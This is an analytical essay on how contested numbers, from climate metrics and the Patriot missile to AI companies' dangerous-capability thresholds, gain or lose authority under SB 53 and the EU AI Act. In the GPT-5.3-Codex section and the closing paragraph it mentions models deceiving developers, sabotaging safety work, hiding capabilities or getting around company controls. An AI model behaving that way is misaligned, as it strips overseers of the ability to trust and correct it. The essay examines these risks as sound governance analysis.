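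A GWP measures trapped heat, which has a complicated relation to temperature. Skodvin considered this a more serious flaw than the choice of horizon. Skodvin and colleagues simulated two ways of making the same cut of about 10 percent in total emissions, as measured with 100-year GWPs. Countries cut carbon dioxide in one simulation, and methane and other short-lived gases in the other. Cutting the short-lived gases slowed the warming at first but led to a much higher temperature in the long run. Most of the difference appeared after 2100, when the IPCC's temperature scenarios stopped. The difference would matter only if countries systematically chose methane cuts over carbon dioxide cuts, which Skodvin thought was perhaps unlikely.

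The IPCC had been publishing the index for six years before anyone tested it properly. In a 1996 draft, the climate scientists Steven Smith and Tom Wigley did so and concluded that "GWPs should not be used for policy analysis". Skodvin repeats a suggestion by the sociologists Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne that researchers had been too busy calculating new values to test whether the values were useful. She adds that the research was interesting in its own right, and that policymakers needed the index so badly that criticism of it was marginal.

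Shackley and Wynne (1997) go further in *Global Warming Potentials*, arguing that ambiguity about what GWPs meant was a major reason people developed them and kept using them. This is plausible for the early years. Scientists could treat the index as a rough way to teach officials that there was more to climate change than carbon dioxide, while officials could treat it as a basis for a treaty, and neither had to correct the other. But once traders used the index to price credits, its official value had to be exact.

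Credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a common coolant, gave some factories an incentive to make more coolant than anyone needed. The Kyoto rules used a global warming potential (GWP) that counted one tonne of the gas as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the credits were valuable, and destroying the gas was cheap. An environmental science textbook from Macmillan blames this incentive largely on the way the Kyoto system assigned value to gases, but the rules for awarding credits were at least as much at fault. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013, and the UN refused them to new factories. Both kept using GWPs.

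Climate negotiators asked the IPCC in 2008 to assess alternatives to the index, and it held an expert meeting in Oslo. Critics still object. *The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change* calls GWP unphysical and arbitrary, and adds that the convening lead author of the IPCC chapter that introduced it has expressed the same doubts. Yet countries still use 100-year GWPs to report their emissions under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Skodvin's 1999 explanation for why GWPs persisted holds up well. Several of the proposed replacements had similar faults, many were too complicated for negotiators, and critics had no better index that was equally simple.

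### The Bali Box

One volume of the IPCC's 2007 report included a small table, numbered 13.7 (p. 776), that showed what different groups of countries would have to do to keep greenhouse gases below certain concentrations. For the strictest limit, which negotiators associated with the 2°C target, rich countries would have to cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. The table gave no figure for developing countries. It listed a "substantial deviation from baseline" in several regions, which meant that emissions there should grow more slowly than they otherwise would.

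That December, governments met in Bali to begin two years of negotiations on a new climate treaty, which they planned to finish in Copenhagen. Lahn and Sundqvist's *Science as a "fixed point"?* describes how the range of 25 to 40 percent brought together groups that wanted different things. The EU had promised a cut of 20 percent, or 30 if others made comparable efforts, so it considered itself already within the range and wanted to push the United States to match it. The G77, a bloc of developing countries, wanted the deepest possible cuts from all rich countries. Environmental groups shared both aims. The United States resisted, and the compromise was to mention the table only in a footnote to the final decision. By then the table was famous, and negotiators called it the Bali Box.

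Supporters of the Bali Box saw it as what science required, and few of them knew how Michel den Elzen and Niklas Höhne had worked out its numbers. The two explained their method in a journal article a few months later. They had collected studies that divided emissions cuts between countries according to different ideas of fairness, and used these to set the range of cuts for each group of countries. One approach, for example, makes countries responsible for their past emissions, and another moves every country towards the same emissions per person. Some of these principles contradict each other, and some had met strong opposition in the negotiations. Den Elzen and Höhne had also left out some proposals as outliers because they considered them politically unrealistic.

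The article added a new figure: if rich countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent, developing countries would have to keep theirs 15 to 30 percent below their baseline. Den Elzen and Höhne presented this as something the box already implied. Their arithmetic was right, because the global limit and the rich countries' share together determine what is left for developing countries. Suppose rich countries emitted 18 units in 1990, developing countries would emit 30 units in 2020 without any new policy, and the global limit was 36 units. A 30 percent cut would bring rich countries down to 12.6 units, leaving 23.4 for developing countries, which is 22 percent below their baseline.

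European governments liked the new range, and the EU put it into its negotiating position in March 2009. At a briefing in Bonn that month, delegates from India, Bolivia and other developing countries asked Höhne why the effort should be divided this way and why 2020 was the right year. Some questioned his personal motives. They now also challenged the original figures, which developing countries had supported when only rich countries had a number. The Copenhagen conference failed to produce the planned treaty. Lahn and Sundqvist think the dispute added to the tensions there, but they don't claim it caused the failure. Such a large conflict over money and responsibility had many other causes.

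Everyone in Bali knew that rich and poor countries disagreed about fairness, but the box hid the fact that accepting its first number and its global limit meant accepting a particular way of sharing the effort. The developing countries changed their behaviour when they found this out, which is good evidence that they had agreed earlier only because they didn't know. They also had an obvious interest in rejecting any number that applied to them, however scientists arrived at it. Lahn and Sundqvist suggest that a more inclusive process might have produced acceptable figures, which is possible, but nobody has tried it.

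The IPCC's next report, published in 2014, did not update the box, although many people had expected it to. The report described several ways of sharing the effort without combining them, and stated that such choices involve value judgements. Courts still used the old range. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent by 2020, instead of the planned 17 percent, and cited the range of 25 to 40 percent as a norm that climate scientists considered necessary. The dispute about developing countries' share made little difference to the court, which had to judge one rich country. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019.

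### The Patriot missile in the Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot them down with Patriot missiles. About 80 Scuds came down in or near the two countries. Patriots "engaged" about 44 of them, which means only that soldiers launched at least one Patriot at each. In February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory of Raytheon, which made the Patriot, that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

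In March 1991 the Army put the success rate at 96 percent. It lowered this to 69 percent in May and to 59 percent in April 1992. With 44 engagements, those rates correspond to about 42, 30 and 26 successes. The 59 percent figure combined rates of slightly over 40 percent in Israel and slightly over 70 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Even when a Patriot hit a Scud, it was not always clear whether the interception had succeeded. The Patriots used in 1991 exploded near their targets and sprayed them with fragments, as Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) explains. The fragments might break up a Scud's body or push it off course while the warhead still fell to the ground and exploded. Whether that counted as a success depended on where the warhead landed. Diverting a Scud from an airbase into the desert prevented harm, but a Scud diverted from its target in Tel Aviv might land on another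 street. Military commanders also cared about the Patriot's political effect. The United States badly wanted to keep Israel out of the war, because Arab members might have left the coalition if Israel had joined in. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, said that the Patriot's success had "ensured" the coalition's solidarity, according to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, part of a US Army history. The Patriot could have had this effect even if it rarely destroyed a warhead, as long as people believed it worked.

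The sociologists Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, use the term "evidential context" for the question a piece of evidence is supposed to answer. The same explosion could be evidence about the missile's radar, the safety of a city, the unity of the coalition or the prospects of a much larger missile defence programme. People moved between these questions without always noticing. *Placebo Defense*, a study of the rhetoric about the Patriot, describes how military officials used the accuracy claim during the war to support a story of triumph, and how advocates of high-tech weapons used it afterwards to justify large payments to the companies that made them.

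Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and his colleague George Lewis studied television footage of the engagements frame by frame. In many recordings they saw Patriots explode well away from the Scuds, followed by explosions on the ground. They concluded that the Patriot had destroyed very few warheads and perhaps none. Critics objected that the cameras could miss the moment when a Patriot came closest, because a Scud falling at two kilometres a second moves about 65 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. This objection has some force when the apparent miss is small, but less when the Patriot misses by hundreds of metres or a warhead explodes on the ground.

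The dispute was also about how to define failure. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman argued that Postol and Lewis had chosen criteria for failure that "all but guarantee" the Patriot could never succeed. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, which gave them a reason to want looser criteria but doesn't make their argument wrong. A panel of the American Physical Society examined the technical dispute. Lewis and Postol (2000) wrote in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* that the panel had correctly rejected the criticism of their analysis. Stein and colleagues replied that the panel had concentrated on details and missed the larger problem with the criteria.

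The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1992 that the available data did not support the Army's assessment. It found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements, or about four Scuds. Many of the other engagements left too little evidence to judge either way, so they cannot all be counted as failures. The critics had the better case on the narrow question of whether Patriots destroyed warheads, and the 96 percent figure was certainly wrong. The Army still kept 59 percent as its official figure.

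This argument applies less to later Patriots. The PAC-3 carries no explosive warhead and has to strike its target directly, so an "intercept" means a collision. But Slate points out that a collision doesn't prove the Scud's warhead was destroyed.

### Nuclear missile accuracy

People could watch the Patriot perform in a war, but nobody has ever fired a long-range nuclear missile at an enemy. Everything governments believe about the accuracy of these missiles therefore comes from tests. Predicting how something will perform in use from how it performed in tests is called projection.

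The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined this step in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of missile guidance. He interviewed many of the engineers involved. Engineers express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads would land. To measure it, the US Air Force picked missiles from their silos, shipped them to California, replaced the nuclear warheads with dummies and instruments, and fired them west across the Pacific at a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic from silos in the Midwest and the Great Plains.

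Critics said this difference mattered. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, and a missile that steers by its own instruments can't measure the variation directly, so its computer needs a good map of gravity along the route. Engineers could correct for errors that recurred on the Pacific route, but they had no chance to do so on the Arctic one. In wartime, crews would also launch with little warning, and many missiles would fly at once, perhaps through the effects of other nuclear explosions. In 1974 even the US Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, told senators that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in the real world. Defenders replied that the laws of physics are the same on every route. They said that satellites had mapped gravity well enough, and that engineers understood each source of error separately and could calculate the total error for a flight they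 had never made.

A small difference in accuracy could have large consequences. The usual formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the greatest distance from which the explosion would still destroy the silo. Suppose, with invented figures, that R is 200 metres and the CEP is 100 metres. P is then about 94 percent, and an attack with one warhead on each of 1,000 silos would leave about 60 intact. If the CEP in wartime were 200 metres, P would fall to 50 percent and 500 silos would survive. The dispute mattered because a country that trusted the lower CEP might imagine that it could disarm its enemy in a surprise attack, but if the higher one were correct, it would face hundreds of missiles in return.

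Many groups used the missile accuracy figures. Military planners used them to assign warheads to targets, and the Air Force cited them when it asked Congress for new missiles. Around 1980, American politicians who feared a "window of vulnerability" relied on estimates of how accurate Soviet missiles were. People who preferred other weapons doubted the figures. Senator Barry Goldwater, an Air Force reserve general who favoured bombers, said in 1964 that the missiles were not dependable. The dispute faded with the end of the Cold War without anyone finding out who was right.

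MacKenzie noticed that confidence in the figures varied with people's distance from the work. Engineers who built and tested guidance systems knew about the awkward results and the assumptions, and were fairly uncertain. People committed to the missile programme who took no part in producing the measurements were the most confident. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons were also uncertain, often more so than the engineers. A curve of uncertainty against distance is therefore high at both ends and low in the middle, and MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough". The term is standard enough to appear in an MIT OpenCourseWare list of terms for students of the book. Collins and Pinch similarly write that people with more direct experience of a case are often less sure about what is right.

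MacKenzie sketched the trough from interviews and didn't survey a random sample of people at each distance. People at the two ends are also uncertain for different reasons. An engineer doubts a particular measurement, while an opponent may distrust the whole organisation that made it. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie’s Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, places the book in the quarrels of the 1990s between scientific realists and social critics of science. A realist can accept most of the book, though. Where a missile fired over the Arctic would have landed didn't depend on what anyone thought, and MacKenzie studies how people came to believe they knew where it would land.

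Projection from a test to actual use always depends on a judgement that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Any two flights differ somehow, and the test data don't show which differences are important. Engineers can run another test to check one of them, but that test also differs from a war. The Patriot's designers faced the same difficulty. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly further, and many broke up on the way down and swerved unpredictably. The targets in the Patriot's pre-war tests had not behaved like this, so good results in those tests were weak evidence of how it would perform against the Scuds. Anyone who had foreseen the difference could have lowered their expectations, but few people outside the Iraqi programme had a reason to think of it.

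### Why some numbers lasted

Historical cases are useful for showing how something happened and in what order. Developing countries supported the Bali Box before den Elzen and Höhne published the second range and attacked it afterwards, so the second range was very likely a cause of the change. Such cases can't show how often shared numbers stay accepted or become disputed, because the famous ones over-represent conflict. Several of the scholars who described these cases were already interested in boundary objects or similar ideas, so they were likely to notice evidence that fitted those ideas. Five cases from two fields can do little more than suggest what to look for.

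The cases differ most clearly in who had to pay. Climate sensitivity did not assign costs to any particular country. GWPs affected everyone's costs, but mostly by letting governments choose cheaper ways to meet their targets, so few of them had a reason to object. The Bali Box failed when one group of supporters discovered that they would have to pay. It lost the looseness that Star considered essential. Developing countries could each decide what "substantial deviation from baseline" meant only as long as they had nothing more specific than that phrase.

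It also mattered who could change the number. The IPCC published regular assessments every few years, in which authors from many countries could revise the range for climate sensitivity. When they raised the lower end and later lowered it again, governments kept using the IPCC's reports. Two European researchers extended the Bali Box on their own in a journal article, and European governments took up the result at once. The US Army revised its Patriot figures more often than the IPCC revised its figures, but it was evaluating its own work and lowered the score as critics pressed it, so each revision made the previous figure look like propaganda.

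Readers could look up the time horizon of a global warming potential (GWP), even if few policymakers did. But until the hearings in Congress, most people who heard President Bush's figure had no way to learn what he meant by "intercepted". A vague public version of a number does less harm when the precise version is easy to find. How many people will look for it is less clear, and experiments with readers of climate reports give better evidence on that than history can.

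The official accuracy figures for nuclear missiles lasted until people lost interest, because nobody could check them against wartime performance. Outsiders could check the Patriot's performance because television crews happened to film its engagements, and the Army didn't control the recordings. Scientists have known about the faults of GWPs since the 1990s, but GWPs remain in use because treaties and markets already depend on them. The long use of GWPs and the nuclear missile figures shows that people found them useful, but it is little evidence that they were right.

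These cases suggest first asking whether the result of a dangerous capability evaluation works against anyone's interests, and whether they knew this when they accepted the test. A result is more likely to remain accepted if readers can trace the headline finding to the exact test conditions, and if someone other than the company can revise it. It also helps to know which differences between the test and real use the testers have checked, and what evidence outsiders could collect themselves. The certainty trough is a reason to ask the people who ran the test how sure they are, because officials and executives who only use the result may be much more confident. An evaluation may go unchallenged for years because it is very good or because no outsider has been able to check it.

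## Documents: what company policies and laws take a result to mean

AI companies have policies, known as safety frameworks, that state what they will do if a model is found to have a dangerous capability. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At first nobody outside the companies could enforce these promises. Since January 2026, however, a California law has required the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the wording of a framework can now determine whether a company has broken the law.

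### Three thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
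|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with potential for catastrophic damage | "High": the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | The model helps people with low to moderate resources enough, in reference scenarios, to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
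| Evidence | No fixed test; an argument from evaluations and other evidence | Automated tests with preset scores, further studies if needed, then a judgement on everything | Early-warning tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
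| What follows | Anthropic keeps its present protections or improves them | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Security measures, and a safety case that the company reviews before outside release |

A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. For example, it might help a biology student grow a known pathogen but be no use for spreading it. OpenAI's wording covers this case because it only requires help with creating the threat. Anthropic's also includes deployment, so Anthropic could argue that the model doesn't meet its threshold. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the help adds.

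OpenAI's definition compares a model with what was available in 2021. Help that a student could already get from a rival's model therefore still counts, because no such model existed then. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was available the month before, every release might add too little to cross the threshold. Anthropic names no baseline here, but it uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

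OpenAI first runs automated tests for which it has chosen "indicative" scores in advance. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action. If the results call for more evidence, the group can order a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The finding rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", which takes into account how good the tests were, and not on the scores alone. OpenAI also treats what any single round of elicitation finds as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

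Anthropic's 2023 policy was more specific than its present one. It included prespecified evaluations and a safety margin, a sixfold buffer between the model tested and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand and the science could not support a precise margin. The present policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that people could differ widely over what counts as a good argument.

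Star expected administrators to replace loose meanings with precise ones. Anthropic has mostly done the reverse, replacing precise meanings with looser ones. The exception is its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it has had to define more and more precisely. In February 2026 the threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean two things, and in April Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant twice the progress in what AI systems can do, not twice the productivity of researchers.

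The July version dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Anthropic's illustration of normal progress is a ninefold gain in effective scale each year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If progress without AI tools would have slowed to threefold a year and the tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but total progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. That choice is defensible, but someone who wanted a warning when AI was doing half the work would have chosen differently.

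Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model above this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at other times.

### What the company must do next

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its summary of that commitment included no condition about competitors. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

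For the biological threshold in the table, Anthropic expects to meet both its own plan and the industry recommendation. For automated research, the two differ greatly. The recommendation calls for a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, even the chief executive, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company plan consists of security research, comprehensive logs, alignment assessments, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and externally reviewed reports. The table lists both in the same row, so a reader could easily quote the recommendation as Anthropic's promise.

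The consequences of a result depend partly on competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model above the research threshold, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or until it loses that lead. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. Two models with identical scores could therefore need different safeguards because of what another company had done.

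These provisions address a real problem, but they make the word "threshold" misleading to anyone who expects a fixed limit with a fixed consequence. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the trust must at least approve a risk report.

### What the laws adopt and what they set

California's law, SB 53, uses the companies' own capability thresholds. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported that the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research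 organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for this law and those of New York and the EU.

California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, if a model contributes in one of several listed ways. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could therefore count as catastrophic in California but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for still larger harms, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it addresses California's definition in separate documents. An official and a company employee could agree that a model poses no catastrophic risk but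 mean harms of quite different sizes.

Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one and a company can't break a promise it never made. For example, Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's has two levels, so a high score on a cyberattack test has defined consequences under OpenAI's framework but none under Anthropic's table. California limits the temptation to cut promises by requiring companies to publish and explain changes to their frameworks, and by requiring the frameworks to cover catastrophic risk as the law defines it, but it doesn't define how much capability is too much.

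The EU's AI Act gives officials more say. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and requires the provider to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these requirements. Under its safety and security chapter, companies still write their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin. Those that sign the code promise not to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable and, with some exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators.

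The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require further safeguards and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company still proposes the threshold, but unlike in California, an official can reject its argument that a model is safe enough even if the company has followed its own policy.

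The code also requires companies to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. In May 2026 the company announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which shows how its practices fit the Californian and European rules and does cover harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI thus has one list of serious risks for its own purposes and a longer one for regulators, so readers need to know which list a statement such as "no threshold crossed" refers to.

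### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the wording of a framework under California's SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on long-running tasks that involve research and tool use. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Days later The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework.

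Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI had held back full automated access to the model and reserved the riskiest security uses for professionals it had vetted. Those safeguards address misuse by people, but the Midas Project complained about the safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model itself deceives its developers, sabotages safety work or hides what it can do.

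A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risks of High cybersecurity capability in one column and the safeguards in the next. The safeguards column includes the instruction "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment", and contains no other condition. The Midas Project reads this to mean that a model OpenAI treats as High needs these safeguards, whatever else it can or can't do.

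OpenAI pointed to a condition in the risks column. The first risk listed there is that the model makes cyberattacks easier to automate and multiply. The second is that a model could get around OpenAI's own controls, and its description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards respond to the second risk, so they apply only to a model with both capabilities. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

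OpenAI's reading has some support. The column is headed "safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by working out how a harm could plausibly happen and then blocking that route. A safeguard against a route that doesn't exist would be pointless. But the other rows in the table don't work this way, since nobody reads the risk column as a list of exceptions to the biological safeguards.

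OpenAI's reading also makes the exemption hard to support with evidence, because it depends on showing that a model lacks long-range autonomy, for which the framework has no established threshold. Long-range autonomy is one of the framework's "Research Categories", which OpenAI set up partly for capabilities that it could not yet measure rigorously. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target, which by definition comes very close to long-range autonomy. It can also qualify by automating the discovery and use of software flaws, which may take much less independence. OpenAI's position makes most sense if GPT-5.3-Codex qualified in the second way.

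The Midas Project's case also has a gap. The sentence it relied on concerns large-scale internal deployment, but the complaint, as Fortune described it, was that the safeguards were missing before the model was deployed. Releasing a model to customers is different from using it widely inside the company. To show that OpenAI breached that sentence, an investigator would need to know how its staff were using the model, and that information isn't in either document.

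OpenAI's other public statements don't settle the matter, because they describe the High threshold differently. In a post on cyber resilience before the launch, OpenAI wrote that a High model could attack well-defended systems remotely through previously unknown flaws, or "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. Under the framework, a High model could automate operations or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice, whether or not those flaws were already known. The post's threshold is therefore lower in accepting assistance instead of automation, but higher in requiring that attacks use unknown flaws against well-defended systems.

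AI Lab Watch's 2025 blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned that the safeguard standard would be hard to apply. It pointed out that misalignment safeguards meet the High standard if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which would be the right test at any level of danger. Even if everyone had agreed that the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, they could still have argued about whether OpenAI had met it.

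Only California's attorney general can bring a case for penalties under SB 53. In February, Fortune reported The Midas Project's allegation and OpenAI's denial, but no ruling from any authority. On the text alone, The Midas Project's reading of the safeguards column was more natural, but OpenAI's was not absurd. The weakest part of OpenAI's position is that it published its interpretation together with the model that needed it. A clarification would have carried more weight if OpenAI had issued it before knowing which model would benefit.

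The disagreement had been concealed, in that people had read the same table for ten months, apparently without noticing that it could mean two things. They noticed when one reading would have put somebody at a disadvantage, as with the Bali Box.

### Borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations have acquired an authority that belongs to technical standards. They use the definition from NIST, the US standards agency, which describes a technical standard as an agreed way of carrying out a process. Experts develop the standard, and a recognised body usually approves it. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, has voting procedures, rules for balancing participants' interests, and ways to handle objections. These procedures give people who never read a standard some reason to rely on it.

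In most industries, engineers use evaluations to check whether a product meets an agreed standard. Abdu and Jacobs contend that in AI, companies produce evaluations first and people then talk about them as if they were standards, although there is little agreement about which test suits which purpose. A company can pick the tests that make it look good, and can use testing itself as proof of expertise. They cite OpenAI, which supports its claim to be leading the way in safety with its work on subjects as different as child protection and elections. Authority over these subjects then moves from experts in them to experts in AI.

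Much of Abdu and Jacobs's evidence is about language. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, calls them "technical tools and diplomatic levers". These examples show how officials and testers talk, but they are weaker evidence that regulators have mistaken a test for an agreed standard. One example points the other way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the testing of AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and funding technical research, and it may have had that effect. But because Amodei described the testing as immature, he is unlikely to have been trying to pass evaluations off as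 mature standards.

The companies' frameworks support the argument better than the speeches do. Each of the three companies defines biological danger differently, chooses its own tests and appoints the people who judge the results. None of the definitions came from a vote or a balanced committee. Yet California binds each company to the thresholds it publishes, which gives them some of the force of a standard without a standard-setting procedure. The European code had more of a procedure, in which thirteen independent experts led the drafting and over a thousand participants contributed. The code sets requirements for thresholds but lets the companies choose the thresholds themselves.

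Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that real standards often fall short. Since about the 1980s, small groups of firms have written their own standards to avoid slow negotiations, and large companies have pushed for complicated ones that keep out competitors. It is therefore a little unfair to compare evaluations with the work of an ideal standards committee. But a company that writes its own threshold doesn't have to persuade even its competitors, as firms in those small groups do.

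Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), questions whether such a threshold measures anything fixed. He describes capabilities as "contested constructions and situated accomplishments". They are constructions because somebody chooses the tasks, the scoring and the label. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in 2023, it reported a "general" capability of 90 percent, against 86.4 percent for OpenAI's rival model. The figure came from a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Google chose to call the result "general".

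Scoring can create the appearance of a threshold. Grill cites research that found some abilities seemed to emerge suddenly in large models because of how researchers measured them. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right half the time, it succeeds on about 0.1 percent of attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds on 11 percent, and at 95 percent per step on 60 percent. Grading each step would show steady progress, but grading only the whole task would show almost nothing and then a leap. Both results would be accurate, but a company that tied its threshold to the whole task would get its warning much later.

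Grill calls capabilities "situated accomplishments", meaning that they depend on who is using the model and how. Users discovered, for instance, that promising a chatbot a tip could improve its answers. The frameworks partly reflect this, since OpenAI's biological threshold is about what a novice can do with the model's help. But labels such as "High capability" leave out the novice and present the result as a property of the model.

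Whether a program can break into a computer doesn't depend on what a company decides to call a capability. Grill is also writing mainly about advertising, where companies gain from impressive scores. He notes that an error in a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard took about $100 billion off the company's value in a day. With dangerous capabilities, companies have conflicting incentives, because a high score advertises a powerful model but may oblige them to delay it. Grill's account is therefore more useful for asking who chose a test than for guessing whether its result is likely to be too high or too low.

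### Rules without standards

The best argument for building rules on evaluations is that the alternative is to wait for standards bodies to agree, while new models appear every few months. The AI Act explicitly allows companies to rely on the code of practice to show that they comply until a European standard exists. A law that named one test and one pass mark would also go out of date quickly. By September 2026 OpenAI's model Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting software flaws, so a pass mark on that benchmark could no longer distinguish between leading models. OpenAI had to build a version with newer flaws, partly because the old ones might have been in the model's training data.

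Publishing thresholds also lets outsiders find problems. The Midas Project compared what OpenAI had promised with what it reported about GPT-5.3-Codex, and raised a question that the company had to answer in public. It did this without access to the model and without running any tests. The comparison was possible only because OpenAI had a published framework, and OpenAI could have ignored the result if SB 53 had not been in place.

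These are good reasons to make companies publish their tests and keep their commitments, but weaker reasons to treat a company's threshold as the level of risk society will accept, because the people who bear the risk had no part in choosing the threshold. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. The European Commission can already do something like this, while California is mostly limited to holding a company to what it wrote.

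### From the text to the practice

A framework shows what a company promised, and comparing versions shows what it changed, but it is harder to learn whether the company kept its promises. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy, in which it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy with others it thought better. It concluded that none of this posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models, which may well be true. But an outsider could not have discovered any of this from the policy alone, and a company that didn't disclose its lapses would have looked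 better than Anthropic.

Documents also record the official reasons for a decision, which may not be the ones that persuaded people. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The admission about subjectivity is unusually frank, but it does not show who in the company had doubts or how strong they were.

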